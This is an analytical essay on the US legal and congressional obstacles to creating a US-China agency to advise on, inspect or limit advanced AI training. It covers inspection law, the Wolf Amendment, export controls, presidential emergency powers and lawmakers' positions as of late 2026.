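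| For a "challenge" inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant. | Beijing would have to supply evidence strong enough to persuade an American judge. |
| An FBI agent accompanies almost every team. | The FBI could watch Chinese inspectors throughout the visit. |
| The President may reject any individual inspector, and no court can review the decision. | Washington could exclude every Chinese national, and Beijing could exclude every American. |
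| Inspectors may not see research data unless the convention requires it. | Records of a training run are research data, so the charter would have to name them. |
| Samples may not leave the country for analysis. | Inspectors would have to examine logs or model weights on American soil. |
| The President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. | He could probably refuse at any site that trains the most advanced models. |

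The last rule is the most damaging. The convention gives its members no general right to refuse a challenge inspection, and arms control specialists warned in the 1990s that other countries would copy the American exception. China would surely insist on the same exception, and each government could then refuse inspections of the sites the other most wanted to see.

Challenge inspections would be difficult even without a presidential refusal. If Chinese intelligence suspected a hidden training run in Texas, China might have to reveal how it knew. Meanwhile, the company could finish the run or move it. Routine inspections are easier to arrange, but the 1998 law allows only one a year at many plants. A developer can train a model in a few months, so a yearly inspection could miss the whole run. An AI law would need to allow continuous monitoring, perhaps by equipment left in the building.

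The same law has detailed rules on trade secrets. If an international inspector takes or reveals a company's confidential information, the company can sue the US government for compensation. The company must give a year's notice and then produce enough evidence to make a leak plausible. The government then has to disprove it. The government must also bar the inspector from various dealings with the United States for at least ten years. If the inspector's country knowingly helped, the President must impose sanctions on that country for at least five years, unless he waives them for national security reasons. Officials and international inspectors who willfully disclose confidential information face up to five years in prison.

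These rules helped make inspection acceptable to chemical companies, whose secrets are valuable but usually limited to particular products. The weights of a leading AI model could be worth many billions of dollars. If an inspector copied them, the Treasury would have to pay, and sanctions would not get them back. Export controls might also forbid showing a Chinese national much of what an inspection would involve.

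The best answer is probably to deny inspectors access to model weights. They could check how many chips a site has and how heavily it uses them without copying the model. The agency could also hire inspectors from third countries, even though its only members would be the United States and China. Senators would accept a Swiss inspector much more readily than a Chinese one, and Chinese officials might likewise prefer a Swiss inspector to an American.

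The 1998 law also bars the government from making a company give up its constitutional rights as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. If Congress repeated that provision, the Pentagon could not require developers to accept warrantless searches in return for contracts.

### Federal power over developers in December 2026

Congress has passed no general law that requires developers to get permission before training an advanced model, and the Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on June 2, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order creates a voluntary period of early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and forbids officials to treat this as a licensing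 requirement. Companies do not have to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

On September 29, technology executives signed an accord at the White House. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Officials also drafted a stronger measure, an order to create a self-regulatory organization for companies with the most advanced models, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Such an organization might have given an international agency a domestic partner, much as the brokerage industry's own regulator works under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

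The government may have more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework that grew out of the June order a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious obstacle even to an advisory agency that wanted to test models. A company that depends on federal contracts and export licenses may also be reluctant to refuse a government request. If Mills (2026) is right in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models. But export licenses only control what leaves the country, so they don't limit what a company may train in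 the United States.

If a developer defied a limit agreed with China, the President would have to find a statute to enforce it.

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones and collect information from industry. Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A President could probably revive the reporting rule, which would help an inspecting agency locate large training runs. Passing the reports to China would be harder, because the act protects confidential business information. The power to prioritize orders would be an awkward legal basis for a ceiling on training, because Congress intended that power to increase production for national defense.

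The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 looks more promising at first, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in February 2026. The act lets a President who has declared an emergency block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Trump used it in January 2021 to order rules that would make American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by 6 votes to 3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs.

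That decision left the President's power to block foreign transactions in place. He could still stop a Chinese company from renting American chips for a training run. A general ceiling on American developers would be much harder to defend, because the act requires that the emergency come largely from abroad and that the property involve a foreign interest. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders or to chips made in Taiwan, but on that reading the act would cover most of the American economy. The President would also be declaring an emergency over a foreign threat to keep a promise to China, the most likely source of that threat.

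Federal agencies would have similar trouble finding the power in older laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance. A ceiling on AI training would easily count as such a question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The government could reply that judges should be more generous when a rule carries out foreign policy. Three justices in the majority in the tariff case rejected a similar argument, but the three dissenters were sympathetic to it, so the reply has some chance of succeeding.

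The Federal Trade Commission has a narrower power to act against companies that deceive consumers. If OpenAI publicly promised to respect a limit and then secretly exceeded it, the commission might have a case, but a company could avoid that risk by making no promise.

A President who wanted to enforce a ceiling would therefore need a new statute. It could be short, as long as it plainly gave a department power to limit training runs, demand records and seek warrants. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, notes that members of the incoming Congress are eager to regulate AI but that their bills would have to survive Trump's veto. If Trump himself asked for the statute to carry out a deal with Xi, the veto would no longer be a problem, but he would have to persuade Congress to regulate American companies as part of an agreement with China.

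## Laws that restrict government dealings with China

American officials would have to work with Chinese officials even if the agency required nothing of American companies, and several laws limit how they can do this. The best known stops two federal offices from cooperating with China. Export controls would probably matter more, because they cover some of the material the agency's staff would want to see.

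### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Republican from Virginia, chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China* describes him as a longtime opponent of cooperation with China because of its human rights abuses. In April 2011 he added a restriction to a spending law that barred NASA and OSTP from cooperating with China without Congress's permission. Congress has renewed the restriction ever since.

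The current version is section 526 of the act that funded both offices for fiscal 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Neither office may use the act's money to plan or carry out any policy, program or contract to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law authorizes it. NASA also may not use the money to host official Chinese visitors. The bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, though few members would have decided how to vote on such a large bill because of one section about China.

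The restriction lapses if Congress does not renew it. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, but stopgap funding laws normally extend such conditions along with the money.

The two offices can make exceptions without a new law. To do so, an office must consult the FBI and certify that the activity poses "no risk" of giving China any technology or information that matters to national or economic security, and that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The office must send the certification to the FBI and the two appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda and a list of the main participants. The committees do not vote on it. NASA used this route in 2023 so that scientists it funds could apply to study moon rocks collected by a Chinese spacecraft.

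A single meeting to agree on definitions of AI risks could probably qualify. A permanent agency would have more trouble, because officials would have to certify "no risk" for work that is mostly exchanging information about advanced AI. The 30-day wait would also keep the science office out of urgent discussions of accidents.

### What counts as bilateral

The act does not define "bilaterally". The Department of Justice's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) concluded that the restriction covers only arrangements that are both two-sided and in some sense cooperative. The science office could therefore keep helping to review Chinese purchases of American companies, because those reviews are regulatory rather than cooperative.

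Wolf himself read the word narrowly. When NASA barred Chinese astronomers from a conference in California in 2013, he wrote to the agency that his law did not apply to meetings of many countries.

An agency with only the United States and China as members would be bilateral on any ordinary reading. Government lawyers could argue that an agency with its own legal personality is a third party, so Americans who deal with it are not coordinating with China. But the restriction also covers planning, and U.S. officials would have to plan the agency with China before it existed.

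The restriction would not apply to a wider agency that included China, at least when the whole membership met, but it might apply to the early negotiations. If the United States talked to China alone first, as it did with the Soviet Union over the atomic agency, the science office could not take part in that stage without a certification. Inviting a few other countries from the beginning would avoid this.

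The restriction does not mention the Treasury, whose secretary, Scott Bessent, has been publicly explaining the 2026 dialogue. The Treasury could lead talks, draft a charter and lend staff to the agency, as could the State Department or the Commerce Department, where the government's main AI testers work. Section 532 of the same act requires Commerce only to send Congress a quarterly report on its employees' official travel to China.

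If the Treasury invited the science office to join its talks, section 526 would still apply to the office. The President could instead send a White House adviser whose salary comes from a different spending act, because section 526 applies only to money provided by the act that contains it.

### A $3,500 dispute

The science office broke the restriction within a month of its passage. In May 2011 its director, John Holdren, met China's science minister for talks on innovation policy. Holdren then spoke at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a much larger meeting convened by the Treasury and the State Department. His office also hosted a dinner for Chinese officials. The office spent about $3,500 on these events, including the time of nine employees.

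The Justice Department defended him that September. It argued that the Constitution gives the President alone the power to conduct diplomacy, including choosing who represents the country, and that talks with China on science are diplomacy. It also argued that Congress cannot use its control of money to take over a power that it could not take directly. The department applied this argument to preparation, travel, translation and even small gifts for the guests.

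Wolf had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for its opinion, and in October it reached the opposite conclusion. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, explained the finding to a House subcommittee on the GAO's behalf. The GAO found that the restriction was clearly worded, and the science office did not deny doing what it prohibited. The GAO concluded that the office had violated both the restriction and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. The GAO took no position on whether the restriction was constitutional, because it presumes that a law is valid until a court finds otherwise. No court seems to have ruled on the restriction since.

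Armstrong noted that enforcement would be up to the Justice Department (The Washington Times, 2011). The department had already told the science office it could go ahead.

Congress could still punish the office through its budget. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* reported that a House committee had approved $3 million for the office, down from $6.6 million, and that the committee had complained of the office's "disregard" for the restriction. The dispute ended with a law that gave the office about $4.5 million and loosened the restriction somewhat by adding the first version of the certification procedure.

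### Who controls diplomacy

The Justice Department's opinion would help a President more in negotiating an AI agency than in running one. The department accepted that Congress may block spending on non-diplomatic work and restrict how officials carry out agreements they have negotiated. For example, Congress could refuse to fund a conference at which American businesses discussed how to meet energy targets agreed with China.

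On this reasoning, Congress could not stop the science office from discussing an AI charter with Beijing, but it probably could stop the office from sending an employee to a joint laboratory for a year to test models. Monitoring falls between these two cases. The department considered it diplomacy to support experts who checked whether China was keeping its promises, as long as further talks required their findings.

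Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the executive branch claims far too much power over diplomacy. *The Runaway Presidential Power over Diplomacy* (Galbraith 2022) separates five powers that government lawyers group together. The President's exclusive powers to represent the country abroad and to recognize foreign governments are well established but narrow. She is much more doubtful of the claims to exclusive control over what diplomats discuss, who they are and what Congress may learn.

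Government lawyers often say that the President alone decides the "time, scope, and objectives" of negotiations, but Galbraith traces the phrase back no further than a 1987 statement by Ronald Reagan. The lawyers also rely on an 1816 Senate committee report that advised leaving negotiations to the President. The committee assumed that the Senate would vote on the treaty, but most agreements today never get such a vote.

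Congress has also given diplomats binding instructions. In 1924 it paid for a delegation to an opium conference on the condition that the American representative sign only agreements that met certain standards, and he cited the condition when he withdrew. A 1947 law committed the United States not to use its veto in the United Nations Security Council over aid to Greece and Turkey, and the Truman administration accepted the commitment without apparent constitutional objection.

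Galbraith would let Congress dictate American votes in international organizations. Congress could also set the goals for negotiating agreements that will not be submitted to it for approval, such as a nonbinding charter for an AI agency. Under this approach, Congress could order the American delegate never to vote for sharing model weights. The Justice Department would say that Congress lacks this power.

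The Supreme Court has not decided how far Congress may regulate diplomacy. In 2015 it held that only the President can recognize foreign governments, but it declined to say that the President has exclusive power over diplomacy in general. In 2024, in a case about Donald Trump's immunity from prosecution, it listed overseeing diplomacy among the President's responsibilities.

Galbraith has the stronger historical argument, but the Justice Department's view matters more in practice because officials follow it and the disputes rarely reach a court. Administrations of both parties have taken that view. A President who wanted the science office to take part in the talks could almost certainly include it, and would mainly risk a fight over its budget.

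### Export controls on what the staff could share

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The rules also treat showing controlled technology or source code to a Chinese national in the United States as an export to China, and letting the person read it on a screen can be enough. Some transfers that government agencies make for official purposes are exempt, but a company that gave the same material to the AI agency's Chinese staff would often need a license.

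Emailing a model's weights to Beijing would be an export, but not every export needs a license. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a category of controls for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a new rule removed the category in November. The Commerce Department can still tell a company that a particular product needs a license, as it reportedly told Anthropic in June.

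The agency's Chinese staff could probably test an American model without receiving its weights. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department has not treated foreigners' use of software over the internet as an export if the software stays on an American server and the users cannot download it or receive any code, license key or controlled technology. The staff could send questions to the model much as paying customers do. They could not study its internal workings this way, so they might miss dangers that its answers do not reveal.

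Test results are easier to share, because a score on a safety test does not normally count as "technology", which the rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A report that explained how a company trained its model might count. Published information is mostly outside the controls, so an advisory agency that published everything would have few problems. But neither government would want to publish the most important results, such as a new way to make a model help with cyberattacks.

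An inspecting agency would also need data about chips. Some of it, such as the number of chips in a building and the electricity they use, reveals little about how to make them. But engineers might need details of a chip's design or internal software to install monitoring equipment that a data center's owner could not fool, and the US government has spent years trying to keep those details from China.

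### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have been able to get around the limits on buying advanced chips by renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop this, which took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The bureau decides applications case by case. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Services that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

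The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centers count together and that the control also covers related software and technology.

Testing a model usually takes much less computing power than training one, so an advisory agency might stay under the threshold. An agency that ran large experiments might exceed it, and the location of its headquarters could then matter. The new rule applies to customers based in China, and May guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires licenses to supply chips to entities with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate. It is unclear whether officials would treat an intergovernmental agency in Shanghai like a Chinese company, but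 this uncertainty would not arise for an agency in Geneva.

The executive branch could remove most of these obstacles itself. The export rules already let the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons receive some controlled items for their official work without a license. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for an AI agency, but the exception would probably have to be narrower because Chinese staff could share what they learned with their government.

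The department has changed its rules on China quickly before. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend the department's restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. Congress did not vote on either change, and some members want to take away the department's discretion to make such changes.

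The Treasury could make it easier to coordinate such changes with the dialogue. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release.

### The Science and Technology Agreement

The United States and China have had a general agreement on scientific cooperation since January 1979, when Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it. Carter made it as an executive agreement, and it set up a joint commission to plan and oversee the work. The two governments used the agreement to arrange projects on farming, health, nuclear safety and other subjects. The commission is a useful precedent for an advisory agency because it was a standing US-China body that lasted for decades through repeated renewals. The Wolf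 Amendment restricted the White House science office, which the agreement had named to coordinate the American side.

The agreement lapsed in August 2024, after two short extensions, while the Biden administration negotiated tighter terms. In December the two governments renewed it for five years, counted from August 27. The new version covers only basic research, and only between government agencies. It excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds protections for researchers, data-sharing requirements, and ways to settle disputes or end the agreement if China does not comply.

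Neither side appears to have announced an end to the agreement, so it should run until August 2029. But it would be a poor legal basis for an AI agency. Officials could argue that testing a model for dangers is different from developing one, but the methods overlap, and critics in Congress would remember that the Biden administration promised to keep AI out of it. Trump and Xi could amend the agreement to allow safety research, though a separate charter would be clearer and no harder to negotiate.

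### Which rules a President can relax

Some less familiar laws would also affect a joint agency. A 1999 law bars the Secretary of Defense from approving contacts with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing certain American capabilities, including nuclear operations and surveillance. The Secretary judges the risk and would probably allow an emergency channel for AI incidents, but joint inspections of military AI would be very hard to justify. A sanctions law passed after the Tiananmen killings suspends most arms exports to China, which would matter if the government classified a military AI model as a weapon.

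| Rule | What the President or his officials can do alone | What only Congress can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | Certify individual activities, or use other departments | Repeal it, let it lapse or authorize an agency by name |
| Commerce Department export controls | Grant licenses, create exceptions or rewrite the rules | Change the 2018 act, including to reduce this discretion |
| Science and Technology Agreement | Amend it with Beijing's consent | Pass a law that restricts or funds the work |
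| Arms export sanctions of 1990 | Lift them by reporting to Congress that this is in the national interest | Repeal them or remove the power to lift them |
| Limits on military contacts of 1999 | Judge whether a contact creates a risk | Remove the limits or add a waiver |
| Secrecy of nuclear weapons designs | Declassify some information | Allow wider sharing of what stays secret |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could restrict even an agency that only compared test results. Both governments want to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and Anthropic has worked on tests for this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. Under the act, information about weapons design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a model's correct answer could be secret. The act generally allows the government to share such information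 only with military allies. American officials could tell their Chinese colleagues that a model had failed the test, but they often could not legally explain how.

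## Opposition in Congress to agreements with China

Congress wrote most of the laws that restrict American dealings with China, and many members want more of them. Members who are tough on China could have any of three attitudes, each of which would affect an AI agency differently. Many want to deny China advanced technology, but they could still support an agency that shares none. Some doubt that Beijing would keep any promise, so they would demand strict inspections or oppose signing at all. Others object to giving international bodies any power over the United States, and would dislike an agency with Britain almost as much as one with China.

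### Keeping chips from China

The wish to deny China technology has the most support in Congress. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Every Republican who voted supported it, as did 146 Democrats. Some of the Democrats who voted no feared that the committee would stir up hostility toward Asian Americans. The committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot send bills to the House floor, so voting for it did not commit members to a particular policy.

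Votes on AI chips are better evidence of opposition in Congress. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let the government control Chinese companies' use of American chips over the internet. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill on tracking advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

| Bill | Leading sponsors | What it would do |
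|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more power over such exports |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (R) | Require location tracking on advanced chips, and make exporters report any that someone diverts or tampers with |
| Match Act | Pete Ricketts (R), Chuck Schumer (D), Jim Risch (R), Andy Kim (D) | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse |
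| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler (R), in the House | Extend export controls to chips that foreigners rent over the internet |

By September, Republican leaders had agreed to put Cotton's and Ricketts's bills into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill. Industry groups lobbied hard against this, though Anthropic did not join them. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology was harmful.

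The defense bill stalled until after the elections, and support for the chip bills then grew because of allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that consensus was growing for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026) reported that lawmakers also wanted closer oversight of how the Commerce Department handles export policy.

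On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. This was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The most important of the chip bills is the AI Overwatch Act. Congressional leaders expected to release the text of the defense bill within days. Both houses would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it. He would be reluctant to refuse, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

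In 2025 the Senate included another of Banks's chip bills in its version of the defense bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it and negotiators dropped it from the final text.

None of this rules out an AI agency. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies kept a joint list of goods, including computers, that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. During the same period, the United States signed its main arms control treaties with Moscow. A member of Congress can want China to have fewer chips and also want inspectors to monitor how it uses the ones it has. The bills would still make negotiations harder. China's government has said that measures like these would severely damage world trade and chip supply chains, and the President could not trade away an export ban set by statute.

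A few members would go further. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to prohibit Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions, which could make some of the work of even an advisory agency illegal. The bill has had far less support than the chip bills.

### Whether China would keep its promises

Members of both parties distrust Beijing. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Semafor asked senators about the planned AI talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he would be "very wary" because he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought it would probably steal intellectual property. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the September summit that the distrust was mutual.

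Banks, the sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, made a fuller case that month in a letter to five senior officials, which his office published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). He called it naive to seek a "grand bargain" or a version of arms control for AI. He argued that China had a long history of breaking its international commitments and that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

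But Banks was open to some cooperation. He proposed that the United States ask China to adopt any policy that the United States would want for its own security even knowing that China might cheat. A rule that American developers must report dangerous incidents could pass this test, since it would help the United States whatever China did. He might therefore accept an advisory agency that compared such reports. A ceiling on training would almost certainly fail this test, because Banks also thinks the United States must be the first country to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research.

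*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, comes to a similar conclusion from older treaties. It supports talks, voluntary norms and a crisis channel but opposes any enforceable limit. It describes two ways an agreement can fail the side that honors it. The other side can leave and build whatever it likes, as Japan did when it gave up the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships in 1934. It can also stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge germ weapons program.

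The naval example is weaker than it looks. Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the American navy was still smaller than the treaty allowed, because Congress had not paid for more ships. But the treaty did hurt the United States by forbidding it to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines.

The Soviet germ program is a more serious warning, since Western governments did not learn how large it was until defectors told them. But President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. The United States gave up almost nothing by signing, so the convention would have passed Banks's test. The convention also had no inspectors, so the Soviet violations are a good argument against a limit on AI without inspections, but a weaker one against a limit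 with them.

R Street doubts that inspections would work, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research program that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that did not. Negotiators could count chips instead. Cotton's bill relies on the American government being able to locate advanced chips, and the devices that do this could also help inspectors confirm how many a Chinese data center has. But they would not cover chips made in China or show what a chip was computing.

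Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further than R Street and regard international AI governance as a diversion at best. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank long skeptical of arms control, published their article. They think China wants limits on AI because it intends to break them, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey, and because it is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

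Opponents also argue that limits on AI cannot work like limits on missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector in the building could not tell which. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and build American AI as fast as possible.

The claim about the courts is too strong. American courts do not enforce every international promise, as *Medellín v. Texas* showed, so the United States could also fail to carry out a limit. But if Congress wrote the limit into law, the claimed imbalance would be real, because OpenAI could not ignore an American statute for long, while a Chinese developer might have its government's quiet support.

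There is also some tension between Dodge and Hochberg's two main claims. They think nobody can usefully inspect or cap computing power, but they want the United States to control who gets it. They admit that some chips evade this control. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities trying to rent such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that an embargo does not have to be perfect, because stopping most of the chips still slows China down, while a single hidden data center could defeat a ceiling on training.

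Their point about who is ahead is harder to answer. Under a shared limit, the country in second place can keep improving until it reaches the limit, while the leader has to wait. An American who mainly fears Chinese superiority would reasonably refuse such a limit, but one who mainly fears that developers will lose control of their own systems has much less reason to care who is ahead. Banks takes both dangers seriously. He notes in his letter that nobody knows whether humans can keep very powerful AI under control, but he still puts winning first.

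### Objections to international bodies

The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI several times. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

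The administration has opposed even a body that only writes reports and has no more power over governments than an advisory agency would. In February 2026, when the United Nations General Assembly voted on the members of a new scientific panel on AI, 117 countries voted in favor and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

Trump again rejected the idea of a global body to govern AI in his speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that the United States was ahead and that he would not stifle the technology, according to ENIKOS's *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of an American report. Within days he and Xi agreed to set up the Super Intelligence Dialogue. He had told the General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

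Trump does not seem to object to all international institutions. In January 2026, he founded the Board of Peace and ordered the United States to leave 66 other organizations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He appears to dislike organizations in which the United States is one member among many, so he might object less to an agency with only two members.

Outright hostility to international bodies is a minority view in Congress. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to take the United States out of the United Nations, and it attracted only a few cosponsors. But a minority can defeat a treaty, and milder distrust of international bodies helped defeat the disability convention in 2012.

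China's plans could strengthen this objection. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposal as an attempt to let Beijing write the rules. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a bad precedent, because some of the technology and training that countries received for peaceful purposes ended up in weapons programs. Senators who share these fears would ask whether a US-China agency might later merge with the Shanghai organization or admit dozens of countries friendly to Beijing. The charter could address these concerns by giving each founder a veto over new members and leaving out any promise to share technology.

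### Members who want an agreement

Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump on September 23, 2026, the day before he was due to meet Xi in Washington. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted a "formal agreement" on how developers build, test and use the most advanced models. They asked for standards on testing, model monitoring, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means to verify that each side was complying.

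The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They do not appear to have proposed an agency or said whether they wanted a treaty. But to verify each other's compliance, the two governments would need something close to an inspecting agency, and a pause would be stricter than the limits in most proposals for a limit-setting agency.

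The senators compared the task to nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union, which produced agreements that each side could check. Dodge and Hochberg read the same history as a record of Soviet cheating, with some justification. In the 1980s the Soviet Union broke the treaty on missile defenses by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. The case suggests that a treaty can survive cheating if the other side can detect it, so the question for an AI agreement is whether anyone could detect a forbidden training run.

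House Democrats had written their own letter five days earlier. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists its 29 signers, including Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat. They asked for shared standards and "red lines", a permanent crisis channel, work to stop advanced AI from spreading to others, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. They did not ask for a binding agreement, and an advisory agency could handle everything on their list. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents a week after the letter.

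Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported on September 14 that another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, was collecting signatures for a letter urging Trump to lead the creation of a global framework for AI. Ansari also signed the Meeks letter four days later.

### Supporting both restriction and agreement

The records of five senators who signed the Van Hollen letter suggest that some members who want an agreement do not oppose the chip bills, and that Congress is therefore not simply divided into a camp for cooperation and a larger camp against it.

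In July 2025, Senator Michael Bennet and other Senate Democrats issued a joint statement against pausing export controls to get a trade deal (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Senate Democratic Colleagues Sound Alarm on President Trump’s Concessions to China*, 2025). That November, eight Democrats wrote to the administration asking it to restore controls it had suspended (Office of Senator Ron Wyden). The AI OVERWATCH Act had six original supporters (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). In May 2026, nine Republicans and seven Democrats backed a resolution urging a tough policy on China before Trump's trip to Beijing (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

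| Signer of the letter seeking an agreement | Support for restricting China |
|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren | Cosponsor of the AI Overwatch Act; signed the November 2025 letter |
| Chris Van Hollen | Signed the November 2025 letter |
| Ben Ray Luján | Signed the November 2025 letter |
| Tammy Duckworth | Joined the July 2025 statement and the May 2026 resolution |
| Maria Cantwell | Not on any of the four documents |

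On September 23, Warren signed the letter seeking an agreement and also joined Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, at a news conference to demand tighter controls on chips. She argued there that Congress should set export policy by law rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives.

The pattern is similar in the House. Meeks and the two colleagues who led the letter with him, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, sit on the committee that approved the chip-tracking bill 42 to 0. None of the three voted against the bill, but some members were absent, so they may not all have voted for it.

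Five senators are a small sample, and the best-known signers may not be typical of the 17. Still, four of the five support both restriction and agreement, so a vote for a chip bill is a poor predictor of a Democrat's vote on an agency. These senators would probably judge an agency by whether it leaked technology to China. They would prefer an inspecting agency whose staff never handled model weights to an advisory one that arranged joint research.

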